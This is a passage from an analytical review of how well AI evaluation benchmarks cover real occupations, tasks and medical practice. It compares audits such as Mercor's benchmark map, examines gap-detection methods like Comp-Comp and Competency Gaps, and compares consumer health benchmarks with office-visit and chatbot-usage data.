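The paper's text gives management 1.4% of the matches, which does not agree with the chart. Either figure is small for a field in which 88% of the work is digital. Law has 0.3% of the matches although 70% of its work is digital, and architecture and engineering have 0.7% although 71% of theirs is. Wang and colleagues suggest that benchmark builders favour fields where instructions are easy to write and results are easy to check.

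Computing reportedly accounts for only 7.6% of American employment, or 5.2 million workers. That implies a total of about 68 million workers, less than half the American workforce, so the percentage may leave out much physical work. Computing's share of all workers would be even smaller.

The concentration is similar for skills. The two most heavily tested, getting information and working with computers, account for 3.1% and 2.4% of employment in the paper's estimate. The paper gives their total as less than 5%, but the two figures add up to 5.5%. The Decoder's *AI agent benchmarks obsess over coding* notes that several skills, including guiding subordinates and developing teams, have no matches.

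These shares depend on how the audit sampled tasks. It took only 300 of the 16,833 tasks in WorkArena, a benchmark of office software, and the same number from several benchmarks with fewer than 1,000 tasks. The 45% for computing therefore depends more on how many benchmarks test programming than on how many tasks those benchmarks contain.

The audit also left out benchmarks in which a model only answers single questions, such as those based on bar exams. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these simpler tests cover many fields that have few agent benchmarks well. The 0.3% for law means that few benchmarks test agents on carrying out legal work, but many others may still test legal knowledge.

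### Mercor's map

Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy*, from October 2026, counts coverage at the finer level of individual tasks. Mercor chose 29 benchmarks and had a language model tag each prompt with every O\*NET task it matched. A task counts as covered if at least five prompts match it. By this rule, the benchmarks cover 924 of 18,797 tasks, or 4.9%. An occupation counts as covered if at least one of its tasks is covered, which is true of 208 of 923 occupations.

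| Job family | Occupations covered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| Legal | 5 of 7 | 71% |
| Business and financial | 33 of 48 | 69% |
| Management | 21 of 56 | 38% |
| Education and library | 9 of 62 | 15% |
| Healthcare practitioners | 12 of 89 | 13% |

Covered occupations average only 4.4 covered tasks each, while O\*NET lists about 20 tasks per occupation. Mercor also found that benchmarks are more likely to cover tasks in occupations with a larger total wage bill. For example, they cover lawyers' tasks heavily but barely cover those of legal secretaries and court clerks, although AI could affect all three occupations to a similar degree.

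Mercor estimates that Americans spend about 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage. It combined the map with another team's estimates, generated by a language model, of how much time each task takes. The map includes every occupation in O\*NET, from lawyers to roofers, so much of the 90% is physical work that a language model could not do. The figure is therefore not the share of AI-suitable work that lacks a benchmark.

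Mercor sells evaluation and training services to AI developers and other companies, so it benefits commercially from a large gap in coverage. In November 2026 it raised $750 million, partly to expand its evaluation work, as its chief executive Brendan Foody announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026). The 29 benchmarks include Mercor's own APEX series, the only benchmarks on which it compared the model's tags with those of human experts.

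Mercor gives several reasons why its map may underestimate coverage. The 29 benchmarks are not a complete or representative selection, and Mercor says the resulting error is hard to bound. It capped the number of benchmarks per job family, which lowers the figures for heavily tested fields such as software engineering. It also excluded saturated benchmarks, so tasks that models already do well may appear to have no coverage. Mercor calls the results provisional and plans to update them as it adds benchmarks.

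### Why the two audits differ

Most of the difference between Wang and colleagues' 56.5% and Mercor's 4.9% comes from how they count. Wang and colleagues divide work into 23 families, while Mercor divides it into 18,797 tasks. Even for a single benchmark, GDPval, coverage falls from 63.4% of work activities to 14.1% of tasks. Some builders avoid the problem by reporting several levels. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) lists 24 broad work activities, 55 intermediate ones and 108 detailed ones for BusinessCaseBench, a set of 615 questions from business school cases.

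Reported coverage also depends heavily on how many matches a task needs to count as covered. If 1,000 matches fell at random on 500 tasks, coverage would be about 86% with a threshold of one match, but only about 5% with a threshold of five.

The results also depend on which benchmarks are included. Wang and colleagues wanted to describe what researchers were building, so they included many programming tests. Mercor wanted a broad set that still challenges leading models, so it limited the number from each field. This partly explains why law looks neglected in one audit and well covered in the other. The rest of the difference comes from what each figure counts. For example, 0.3% of about 19,000 matches is nearly 60, which is enough to give several legal occupations a task with five matches.

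Meeting either threshold does not show that a benchmark can measure performance on a task. If a model gets about half the questions right, a score based on five questions has a standard error of 22 percentage points. A single O\*NET task can also include very different kinds of work. One of the 22 tasks for lawyers is to draft and review legal documents, including wills, patent applications, mortgages and leases. Five prompts about leases would be enough for this task to count as covered, so a law firm that wants to use a model for wills would have to read the prompts to see whether any involve wills.

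### Gaps in the list

An audit can identify a task missing from a benchmark only if that task is on the audit's list. For *TaskNet* (Wang, Haupt and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford team interviewed 132 workers in six occupations and built new task lists from their accounts. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists* that the interviews revealed 79 tasks with no counterpart in O\*NET. A benchmark could include questions on every O\*NET task for these occupations and still miss all 79.

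The interviews also had gaps, matching only 75% of the tasks that O\*NET lists for the six occupations and 72.5% of the activities in employers' job advertisements, according to EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O\*NET Database* (2026). There were only 22 interviewees per occupation on average, so some of the unmatched tasks may be ones that nobody happened to mention, while others may be work that few people still do. Asking a larger group of workers how often they do each unmatched task, as a licensing body does in a job analysis, would help distinguish the two.

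## Can gaps in coverage be found from the texts themselves?

Some fields have no task list as detailed as O\*NET, but nearly every field has documents such as guidelines, manuals and research papers. Several research groups have looked for gaps by comparing a benchmark's questions with such documents, or with the concepts a language model has learned. Software can do this for thousands of questions, but the gaps it reports depend on what it compares the questions with.

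Most of these methods rely on text embeddings, which turn each passage into a list of numbers that serve as its coordinates in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Passages with similar meanings tend to lie close together, so a gap appears as a region with many documents and few benchmark questions.

### Comparing questions with documents

The simplest method measures how far each passage in a document collection lies from the nearest question. *Methodological Framework for Quantifying Semantic Test Coverage in RAG Systems* (Broestl, Struever and colleagues, 2025) proposed it for chatbots that look up answers in an organisation's own files. The paper's basic coverage score is 1 minus the average distance. If five passages lie 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7 from their nearest questions, the average is 0.3 and the coverage is 0.7. The passage at 0.7 is the most likely gap. The score is useful only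 for comparing one set of questions with another, because a perfect score would require questions that repeat the documents.

Comp-Comp, short for comprehensiveness and compactness, compares densities instead. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking for Domain-Specific LLMs*, designed it to build a benchmark from scratch, so it selects documents as well as questions:

1. Software gathers material about the field. An encoder, the model that computes embeddings, gives each passage its position. Chen and colleagues used one called GTE-Large.
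2. The software adds the material to a collection in batches. It skips a batch as redundant unless the correlation between the batch's density and the collection's is below a threshold, *t_c*, which they set at 0.05.
3. Templates and a language model produce a first set of questions from the whole collection.
4. The software estimates the density of documents and of questions at each point and takes the logarithm of their ratio.
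5. Where documents are dense relative to questions, it generates more questions from those documents. A second threshold, *t_d*, controls how much of the gap to fill. They set it at 0.6.
6. Steps 4 and 5 repeat. The builders also add questions from public forums and lists of frequently asked questions.

For *m* texts at positions *e*₁ to *e*ₘ, the density at a point *d* is

*f*(*d*) = (1/*mh*) Σ exp(−‖*d* − *eᵢ*‖² / 2*h*²)

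where ‖*d* − *eᵢ*‖ is the distance between the point and a text. A text at exactly that point adds 1 to the sum, and a very distant one adds almost nothing. The bandwidth, *h*, determines how quickly a text's contribution falls with distance. The gap score is then

gap(*d*) = log(*f* for documents ÷ *f* for questions)

In an invented example, a medical collection has 1,000 documents on four topics, and the benchmark has 100 questions. If all the texts on a topic share one position, and the topics are very far apart, the density at each topic is its share of the texts divided by the bandwidth *h*, so *h* cancels out of the ratio between the collection's density and the benchmark's.

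| Topic | Documents | Questions | Ratio of shares | Gap score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 400 | 20 | 2.0 | 0.69 |
| Heart disease | 300 | 30 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Infections | 200 | 40 | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| Back pain | 100 | 10 | 1.0 | 0 |

Cancer is the only gap, with 40% of the documents and 20% of the questions, so the software would write more questions about cancer.

The published formula for this step, equation 8, appears to contain a mistake. It takes the gap points from the questions instead of the documents and, under the paper's earlier definition of the ratio, divides question density by document density. In the example, it would select infections, which already have twice their share of questions. The table above follows the evident intention instead, because the accompanying text describes filling under-represented parts of the document collection and the question generator needs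 documents as input.

The threshold *t_d* is also confusing because, under the formula, a higher value should produce fewer gap points, but in the experiments it produced more questions, from 424 at 0.1 to 4,070 at 0.9. Chen and colleagues have released their code, which is worth checking before relying on the equations.

### PolyBench

Chen and colleagues used Comp-Comp to build PolyBench, a set of 24,883 questions about one university. One template produces questions about which professors in a department graduated from a particular school. About 56% of the questions concern staff, 22% concern courses and 11% come from departmental documents. The remaining 11% come from forums and frequently asked questions, the only sources that reflect what people wanted to know. Five of the benchmark's ten groups contain exactly 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 questions, so someone probably chose those sizes by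 hand.

The paper says PolyBench needs only 1.7% of potential questions and gives 24,883 as the total. The 1.7% figure seems to come from an experiment in which the method, with *t_d* at 0.1, selected 424 of 24,591 questions. It therefore describes a small test subset rather than PolyBench's share of all possible questions.

Five models scored on average 13.5% lower, in relative terms, on the 424 questions than on the full pool. Chen and colleagues conclude that ordinary benchmarks contain too many questions from areas where models happen to do well. Most of the average drop comes from two weak models, Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B, whose scores fell by about 30%. The other three models' scores changed by between −6% and +1%.

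Chen and colleagues also used the method to cut MedQA from 1,273 questions to 28. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 68.4% to 78.6%, which they present as evidence that the smaller set works. But a higher score does not make a benchmark better, and with 28 questions the standard error is about 8 points, so the rise could easily be chance. The reduced set would also average fewer than two questions for each of the 15 clinical situations that Alaa and colleagues used in their audit of MedQA.

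### Testing a gap detector

One way to test a gap detector is to delete everything in one region of a collection and check whether the detector finds the hole. *Do Embedding-Map Distances Guide LLM Ideation?* (Aguilar Martín, 2026), a study of whether gaps can suggest new ideas, did this with maps of computer games, research papers and patents. One score compared each region with random draws from a single Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution fitted to the whole collection. The probability that it ranked a region with a hole above one without was 0.45 to 0.59, depending on the map, which is no better than chance. This score mainly reflected the size and position of the regions. Three scores based on how sparse each region is mostly succeeded, with probabilities of 0.74 to 0.99.

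Comp-Comp also measures density around each point, but its bandwidth may be too wide to detect local gaps. Many encoders produce embeddings of length 1, so two texts can be at most 2 apart. At the bandwidth Chen and colleagues use, *h* = 5.0, the furthest possible text would still count 92% as much as one at the same point, so density would be nearly equal everywhere. This bandwidth makes more sense on a two-dimensional map, and they do describe their collection as growing from 20 × 20 to 75 × 75 units, but their formulas include no such map. Removing texts from known regions and checking whether the method finds the gaps would show whether it works at this bandwidth, but they do not report such a test.

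A benchmark's questions can neglect some of the topics in its documents, and this can affect scores. In *Coverage, Not Averages*, Klearman, Revutchi and colleagues (2026) examined NFCorpus, a medical benchmark for search systems with about 3,600 documents and 323 queries. They had GPT-4o-mini extract the diseases, methods and other entities in each document, and grouped these into 326 topics. Twenty-six of the topics had 17.3% of the documents but only 1.1% of the queries. One of them, immune cells and their functions, had 122 documents and one query. The search systems tended to do worse on rarely tested topics, so the average score was higher than it would have been with more even testing.

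Klearman and colleagues then had a language model write new queries for the neglected topics. The share of topics with at least one query rose from 50.9% in the original benchmark to 90.3% in the generated set. The size of the original gap is uncertain because the paper reports 182 topics without a query in its main text but 42 in an appendix.

### Looking for gaps inside a model

*Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called Competency Gaps, which compares a benchmark's questions with a list of concepts extracted from a language model and needs no document collection.

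When a model processes a word, it computes a long list of internal numbers, called activations. Each number usually helps represent many unrelated concepts, which makes the list hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild these activations by combining a few entries from a large dictionary. Ideally, each entry corresponds to one concept. A language model labels each entry based on examples of text that activate it strongly. The dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B has about 65,500 entries, with labels such as "Cooking time durations in recipe instructions".

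For each question *i*, the method averages the activation of concept *c* over all the tokens (words or parts of words), which gives *s*(*c*, *i*). The concept's coverage in a benchmark is

coverage(*c*) = Σ *s*(*c*, *i*) ÷ the average of this sum over all concepts

The sum runs over the questions, and a value of 1 means average coverage. The coverage of a group of benchmarks is the mean of their coverage values.

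Suppose the dictionary had only four concepts, one for each topic in the earlier example, and each question activated the concept for its topic with a strength of 1. The sums would be 20, 30, 40 and 10, with an average of 25, so coverage would be 0.8 for cancer, 1.2 for heart disease, 1.6 for infections and 0.4 for back pain. Competency Gaps would report back pain as the largest gap, although Comp-Comp gave it a gap score of zero. The results differ because Comp-Comp compares the questions with the mix of documents, while Competency Gaps compares them with an equal mix of concepts.

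Bohacek and colleagues applied the method to ten general benchmarks of factual accuracy, mathematics, reasoning and social bias. Coverage was far above average for a few concepts and well below it for most. The ten best-covered concepts included the start of a new conversation and discussions of English Premier League football.

The paper found 314 concepts missing from all ten benchmarks. It reports this as 1% of the dictionary, but 314 is closer to 0.5% of the 65,500 entries. Many of the missing concepts concern an AI system's own behaviour, such as explaining its limitations or why it needs more information. Others are legal, such as regulatory classification and compliance.

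The method may account for some of these results, because for these benchmarks it was applied only to the questions and not to the models' answers. A question can test whether a model asks for missing information without containing any text about asking. Bohacek and colleagues included the answers when they analysed Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' responses. Refusing inappropriate requests was still among the concepts with the lowest coverage, so the pattern is probably not just a side effect of leaving out the answers.

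Individual benchmarks miss far more concepts than the ten do together. Nine of them miss at least 30% of the dictionary, but most concepts are irrelevant to any given benchmark. Bohacek and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash which concepts could plausibly affect accuracy on each of 12 benchmarks, the original ten plus two programming tests. The table shows some results for two models' dictionaries.

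| Benchmark | What it tests | Relevant concepts, Llama 3.1 8B | Relevant concepts, Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectara | Factual accuracy | 34.5% | 44.3% |
| Natural Questions | Factual questions | 30.7% | 53.1% |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 11.2% | 13.6% |
| WinoGrande | Short pronoun puzzles | 4.9% | 8.2% |

A long list of missing concepts is therefore of little use until someone decides which ones belong in the benchmark. That decision defines the target domain, the judgement that an automatic method was supposed to avoid. The answer also depends on which dictionary is used. For Natural Questions, the relevant share is 30.7% with one dictionary and 53.1% with the other.

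The method finds real gaps. With a dictionary for another model, Qwen3-4B, it indicated that MMLU had almost no questions combining Cuba with military conflict. A keyword search and a manual review confirmed that MMLU has no questions about the Cuban Missile Crisis. The method also found little coverage of compilation and computer security in SWE-Bench, a programming benchmark built from 12 software projects, none of which is a compiler or a security tool.

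The method also produces false alarms. With a dictionary for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, it lists "mathematical reasoning and trigonometry" among the concepts missing from the ten benchmarks, although two of them, GSM8K and MATH, consist entirely of mathematics. A dictionary can contain several near-duplicate entries, so perhaps the mathematics questions activated other entries with similar meanings.

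Bohacek and colleagues repeated the analysis 100 times, each time removing a random fifth of the questions, and the coverage scores barely changed. This shows that the results do not depend on a handful of questions, but the score for a wrongly labelled concept would be just as stable.

### Text, skill and the target mix

A document collection is a sampling frame and has its own selection bias. Suppose 10% of the questions patients ask in the earlier example concern cancer, 20% heart disease, 30% infections and 40% back pain. To match this mix, 30 of the original benchmark's 100 questions would have to change topic. If the benchmark matched the documents perfectly, 40 would have to change, so filling the gap would make the benchmark less representative. Comparing the benchmark with the documents cannot reveal that back pain is badly under-represented in both.

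Broestl and colleagues similarly criticise tools that generate test questions from documents, because these tools measure what the documents cover rather than what users might ask. Their own method starts with existing questions but first removes any that seem unrelated to the documents. Some of those questions may be irrelevant, but others may concern something that users need and the documents lack, so a builder should read the unrelated questions before deleting them.

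Covering subjects evenly is also a choice of target mix. Comp-Comp's redundancy rule favours documents on new subjects over more documents on familiar ones, even if people ask about the familiar ones much more often. This choice can affect which model scores higher. Klearman and colleagues compared two embedding models for search on 1,000 resampled versions of NFCorpus, and OpenAI's model won 32.2% of the time when every query counted equally and 63.3% when every topic did. They point out that the real mix of queries is often unknown, and recommend reporting results for each topic.

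Similar texts can also require different skills. A question about the usual dose of a drug may differ by only a few words from one about the dose for a patient with kidney failure. An embedding would probably place the two close together, and a rule against redundancy might discard the harder one. In Klearman and colleagues' data, the standard deviation of search quality was 0.31 across all NFCorpus queries and 0.29 within topics. Topic therefore explained only about an eighth of the variance, so error within categories could still be large.

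The reverse problem arises when people use different words for the same thing. NFCorpus includes the query "Raw Food Diet Myths", but the relevant documents use scientific terms. Search systems did poorly on such queries. A gap detector based on text similarity could likewise report that a topic has no questions when there are several questions about it in everyday language.

Finally, no method can find a gap in a concept that its encoder does not represent. Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge this limit for Competency Gaps, and it is more serious in a specialised field. If a small general model has no separate concept for a rare disease, the disease cannot appear on the list of missing concepts. Bohacek and colleagues chose a model's internal concepts over text embeddings because embeddings are harder to interpret and do not show what the model under test represents, but this choice means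 the list of gaps can change with the model. Chen and colleagues recommend Comp-Comp mainly for closed domains, where a builder can collect a finite and fairly stable body of knowledge. A university's staff and courses fit that description much better than medicine does.

### Do fuller benchmarks predict real performance?

Neither Chen and colleagues nor Bohacek and colleagues show that filling gaps makes a benchmark's scores better at predicting real performance. Chen and colleagues mainly compare scores on selected questions with scores on the full set, but this comparison cannot show whether either set of scores is accurate.

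Five experts also rated 100 answers, and their ratings sometimes moved in the opposite direction from the benchmark scores. When LLaMA3-8B could look up university documents, its score for overlap with the reference answers rose from 0.19 to 0.35, but the experts' average rating for correctness fell from 3.53 to 3.27 out of 5. This is a grading problem that better coverage would not solve.

Bohacek and colleagues come closest to testing a prediction. Their method had suggested that Qwen3-4B did badly on questions involving foreign languages and names. They wrote one logic problem and ran it ten times with unnamed characters and ten times with characters called Omar and Mahmoud. The model answered correctly eight times without the names and three times with them. If the names made no difference, a gap at least this large would still occur about 7% of the time. The experiment also tests only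 a weakness of the model, so it doesn't show whether adding questions to a benchmark improves the benchmark's predictions.

A direct test would compare two expanded versions of the same benchmark, one with new questions in the gaps and one with the same number of new questions on random topics. Researchers would then check which version's scores came closer to the models' accuracy on a separate sample of real queries. The random version is necessary because adding any questions reduces sampling noise.

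## How closely do medical benchmarks match medical practice?

Governments publish statistics on why people see doctors, so a medical benchmark can be compared with the care that patients receive. Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026), in *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, made this comparison for questions from the general public. The team, all employees of Apple, pooled six public benchmarks with 20,034 queries and removed 1,327 that seemed to come from health professionals. The other 18,707 came from very different sources:

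| Benchmark | Kind of query | Queries | Median length (words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthSearchQA | Search-engine questions | 3,173 | 7 |
| MashQA | Search-engine questions | 3,490 | 8 |
| MedRedQA | Posts to a medical forum | 5,081 | 150 |
| HealthBench | Simulated chatbot conversations | 3,692 | 16 |
| Google Fitbit, sleep | Prompts about data from wearable devices | 1,521 | 659 |
| Google Fitbit, fitness | Prompts about data from wearable devices | 1,750 | 414 |

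Rajkomar and colleagues gave each query a profile of 16 fields describing its context (such as the patient's age group and any test results), its topic and its intent (what the person wants to know or do). GPT-5.2 filled in the fields from written definitions, except for the Fitbit prompts, which a script labelled by fixed rules.

To check GPT-5.2's labels, Claude Opus 4.5 separately tagged 4,967 HealthBench queries. The two models agreed on 90% of tags on average and on 84% of the main intents. Two physicians then reviewed 80 of these queries, half chosen because the models had disagreed, and rated about 97% of GPT-5.2's tags as reasonable. This is a lenient test because different tags can both be reasonable. A question about what to eat with diabetes could count as health education or as managing a condition, and the measured share of chronic care depends on that choice. The paper's main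 text reports no significant difference between the two models' overall distributions, but its supplement lists several, including for specialty and detailed intent. Neither check covered the search questions or the forum posts.

The queries differed greatly from medical practice in some respects. Managing a chronic condition was the purpose of 5.5% of queries, while chronic conditions are the main reason for 39% of visits to doctors' offices in the United States. Prevention accounted for 2.7% of queries and 23% of visits. New symptoms accounted for almost the same share of both, at 24.2% of queries and 24% of visits. Only 4.6% of queries concerned people over 65, who see doctors more than three times as often as adults under 45. Self-harm and suicidal thoughts together made up less than 0.7% of queries. Text copied from a medical record, such as a discharge summary, appeared in 0.6%.

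### Office visits as a yardstick

People often visit a doctor for things a chatbot cannot provide, such as a vaccination or a renewed prescription. Someone with stable high blood pressure may have several appointments a year and never ask a chatbot about the condition. People also ask chatbots things they would not book an appointment for. General health education and wellness advice make up half of the pooled queries, and the visit statistics have no matching categories. If the comparison is limited to symptoms, chronic care and prevention, the share for chronic care is 17% of queries and 45% of visits, which reduces the gap from sevenfold to less than threefold.

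The labels also miss some queries about chronic illness, because each query has only one main intent. A question about the side effects of a diabetes drug, for example, counts as a medication question. The figures for individual diseases also depend on which label is used. The main text reports 244 queries on diabetes, counting only those with diabetes as their topic, while the supplement counts 350 that mention it.

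The age figures are hard to interpret because 89% of the queries do not state an age and are labelled "adult (age unspecified)". Rajkomar and colleagues describe this group as a "standard adult", but some of these people may well be over 65. Of the 861 queries that do concern over-65s, 659 are Fitbit prompts, which the team produced by turning each of 189 case studies into three or five prompts. Without the Fitbit data, over-65s would account for 1.3% of queries. The right share for a consumer chatbot is also probably lower than over-65s' share of doctors' visits, since a poll cited in the paper found that younger adults use AI more for health advice.

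### Chatbot conversations as a yardstick

A consumer benchmark can be compared more directly with records of what people ask chatbots. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that one in four of ChatGPT's more than 800 million regular users asks about healthcare each week. *How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026) sorted over 500,000 conversations with Microsoft's chatbot into 12 intents. Rajkomar and colleagues cite it as finding that nearly one in five concerned personal symptoms or managing a condition. The two closest categories make up 30% of Rajkomar and colleagues' own pool, so by this measure the benchmarks do not under-represent these two kinds of question combined.

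Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, used the same 12 intents and reported symptoms and care separately. They recruited 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, who donated their full chat histories. These histories contained 15,555 conversations about health. The table compares the range across the four countries with the benchmarks and with American office visits. The categories match only roughly, and a dash means there is no comparable figure.

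| | Six benchmarks | HealthBench alone | Office visits | ChatGPT conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms | 24.2% | 37.5% | 24% | 15.1–17.6% |
| Managing a condition | 5.5% | 8.0% | 39% | 12.1–15.7% |
| Prevention | 2.7% | 7.2% | 23% | – |
| General health information | 29.3% | 7.7% | – | 28.3–48.9% |

The users asked about managing a condition almost as often as about symptoms, whereas the six benchmarks have more than four symptom queries for each one about managing a condition. Rajkomar and colleagues are right that the benchmarks under-represent this kind of care, but by a factor of two or three rather than seven. HealthBench comes closer on condition management but by this measure has far too few requests for general information, perhaps partly because its developers selected conversations for difficulty.

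The ChatGPT sample has its own selection bias. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella recruited users through a crowdsourcing site, and only 36 Indian users and 21 Pakistani users were aged 36 or over. In India and Brazil, older users asked about symptoms more often, so an older sample would probably have produced a different mix. GPT-4o-mini labelled the messages by intent, and one author agreed with its labels on 82 of 100 messages.

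The mix of health questions also varies by device. Axios' *Phones fuel more personal AI prompts* (2026) reports that Copilot users on phones were far more likely to ask about specific symptoms, while those on computers more often asked broad research questions. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), a study of health questions in chatbot datasets, classified about 10% of them as "other", including questions about whether a treatment is legal in a particular country.

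Logs can also show whether a benchmark's format is realistic. In the pooled benchmarks, 92% of queries are a single message with no further conversation. Similarly, most conversations (81.5%) in *Directional AI Advice* (2026), a healthcare experiment with a patient chatbot, consisted of one message and one reply. HealthBench has a larger share of longer conversations, at 41%.

The evidence on medical documents is thinner. *Evaluating the Utility of Personal Health Records in Personalized Health AI* (2026) lists the interpretation of lab results and clinical documents among the recurring themes in health questions to Google's Gemini app. This confirms that people bring such documents to chatbots, but we can't tell from a list of themes whether 0.6% is too low. For suicidal thoughts, the stakes matter more than the frequency.

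### Wrong shares and missing questions

Rajkomar and colleagues write that current benchmarks provide "no evaluation evidence for these categories at all". That claim is too strong for chronic care, where the six benchmarks contain 1,037 queries. The next table shows how many queries HealthBench contributes to each category, and the standard error for a model that gets half of them right, assuming each answer is either right or wrong.

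| Category | Queries in all six | Queries in HealthBench | Standard error on HealthBench (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managing a condition | 1,037 | 297 | 2.9 |
| Prevention | 513 | 264 | 3.1 |
| Lab results | 981 | 82 | 5.5 |
| People over 65 | 861 | 70 | 6.0 |
| Text from medical records | 110 | 17 | 12.1 |
| Suicidal thoughts | 73 | 9 | 16.7 |

HealthBench has enough queries about managing a condition to estimate how well a model helps people do so, but these queries count for little in the overall score. It has too few queries involving suicidal thoughts or text from medical records to support a useful estimate for either, so builders would have to write more.

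The crisis queries are also in the wrong format. Of the 73 that mention suicidal thoughts, 62 are forum posts and only four are part of a longer conversation. A chatbot may respond well to a first message about suicide and then become less careful as the person keeps talking, and four conversations are far too few to test for this.

### An audit of 56 benchmarks

Most medical benchmarks, including those based on exams and scans, are not among the six consumer ones. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) audited a broader set of 56, including MedQA and HealthBench. They found 482 publications from 2018 to mid-2025, narrowed these to 85 candidates and chose the 56 mainly by citations or acceptance at a leading venue.

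They used a checklist of 46 criteria called MedCheck, which covers a benchmark's design, data, technical methods, validity and documentation. A version of GPT-4o with web search suggested a score of 0, 1 or 2 for each criterion, and three language-processing researchers with experience in clinical informatics checked and corrected the scores. On five benchmarks that all three scored independently, their agreement beyond chance was 0.78. Some of the results were:

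| Weakness | Share of the 56 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No alignment with a formal medical standard, such as the international disease classification | 50% |
| Not diverse or representative enough | 66% |
| No convincing analysis of content validity | 46% |
| Contamination not addressed | 88% |
| No test of whether models can express uncertainty | 91% |
| No clear maintenance plan | 80% |

Some of these percentages differ between the main text and the appendix. For example, the appendix reports that 39% of benchmarks lack a clear definition or discussion of diversity, so the 66% presumably includes benchmarks that addressed it only partially. The auditors also gave a zero whenever the public documents lacked the necessary information, so a carefully built but poorly documented benchmark would score badly.

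Chen and colleagues counted how many benchmarks cover each group of diseases. Diseases of the muscles, bones and connective tissue had the most (16), followed by diseases of the skin (15) and respiratory system (14), then cancers (13). Mental disorders and diseases of the blood and immune system were among the least covered. By specialty, surgery had the most benchmarks (12), followed by general practice (11) and medical imaging (9), while rehabilitation, occupational health and child health care had few. Chen and colleagues attribute the pattern to data, since X-rays and pathology slides are publicly available and easy to turn into standard questions, whereas a psychiatric diagnosis often depends on interviews and a person's life history.

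These are counts of benchmarks rather than questions, so a set with one question on skin disease could count as much as one with a thousand. The counts are also surprisingly low, because the 56 benchmarks include several exam-based sets, and exams such as those behind MedQA cover most of the body. One would expect more than 16 to cover the most common disease group. The counts probably reflect what builders reported more than what the questions contain.

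The audit also gives each benchmark a coverage score:

coverage = (disease groups covered + medical departments covered) ÷ (all disease groups + all departments)

The 56 benchmarks scored 21.8% on average. The formula uses the whole of medicine as the target domain, even for a benchmark with a narrower purpose. If the lists of disease groups and departments had 50 entries in total, a skin disease benchmark that covered one of each would score 4%, however well its questions represented dermatology. EndoBench, one of the 56, tests only the analysis of endoscopy images, so a low score would not be a flaw. The average still shows that a typical medical benchmark covers a small part of medicine, at least nominally.

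Only one of the 56 benchmarks had any empirical evidence on whether its scores match clinical performance. Chen and colleagues examined whether benchmarks with better checklist scores predict clinical performance better. They compared three models' scores on three benchmarks with the models' results on 100 published clinical cases. Even the benchmark with the worst checklist score had a correlation of 0.93 with results on the cases, and three models are too few to distinguish that from the best benchmark's 0.995.

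### Whom the benchmarks serve

*InclusionMed* (2026), an open project to evaluate medical AI, sorts benchmarks by whose needs they represent (patients and the public, healthcare professionals, or healthcare administrators) and by the ability they test (knowledge, reasoning, or carrying out tasks). The team started with 388 candidate benchmarks published between May 2023 and September 2026, screened them with help from a language model, and ran eight models on the eight benchmarks that passed.

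The team then removed four of those benchmarks. Three were saturated, with the top three models all scoring at least 85 out of 100. On the fourth, HealthBench, the eight models' scores were too close together. The team added its own private benchmark on diagnosis, for a total of five. These cover three of the nine cells in the grid: professionals' reasoning, professionals' tasks and administrators' tasks. None of the five is mainly for patients and the public.

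The row is empty even though such a benchmark exists. By Rajkomar and colleagues' count, nearly three-quarters of HealthBench's queries came from consumers, but InclusionMed excluded it for failing to separate models. The grid also assigns each benchmark to a single cell based on its most common type of task, so a benchmark with 40% patient questions could count only towards professionals. Still, a patient group looking for a current test that distinguishes the leading models would find none in this collection.

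Of the 1,034 tasks in the five benchmarks, 37% cover clinical assessment and diagnosis, 33% cover treatment, and only seven (0.7%) cover follow-up and monitoring. Much of the care for a chronic illness is follow-up, so the gap that Rajkomar and colleagues found in consumer benchmarks also appears in tests for professionals. MedHELM's clinician-checked task list could help benchmark builders decide which kinds of follow-up to add.

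InclusionMed could identify a country for 338 tasks, and 318 of those were set in the United States. Of the 388 candidates, 88% included English and 69% listed an American or Chinese institution first. In the consumer pool, malaria appeared in only 39 of the 18,707 queries and tuberculosis in 25, although the two diseases together kill over 1.8 million people a year.

### Do models do worse where tests are scarce?

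Rajkomar and colleagues argue that nobody can know without testing whether models perform worse on the missing categories. InclusionMed offers some evidence, because it broke down HealthBench Professional results by specialty. The table shows scores for the ten models that ranked highest on its overall index.

| Specialty | Median score | Range across ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Obstetrics and gynaecology | 60.6 | 43.3–74.0 |
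| Internal medicine | 58.2 | 41.4–65.0 |
| General practice | 53.5 | 34.6–68.5 |
| Surgery | 51.5 | 36.0–59.0 |
| Paediatrics | 49.9 | 36.8–56.5 |
| Psychiatry | 49.4 | 23.0–70.2 |

Psychiatry and paediatrics, two fields that many benchmarks neglect, have the lowest median scores. All ten models scored lower in paediatrics than in internal medicine, one of them by only half a point. The results for psychiatry are less consistent. Four models, including GPT-6 Astra, scored higher there than in internal medicine, while Kimi K3 scored 25.4 in psychiatry and 51.8 in internal medicine. A buyer interested in mental health would therefore learn little from the median psychiatry score.

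Specialties with few tasks do not always have low scores, however. In InclusionMed's collection, obstetrics and gynaecology and psychiatry each have between 43 and 64 tasks, but obstetrics and gynaecology has the highest median score of any specialty. Surgery has 202 tasks and a low median score. All the models also answered the same questions, so a specialty's low score may mean that its questions were unusually hard. OpenAI included cases designed to make models fail, and it may not have spread them evenly across specialties.

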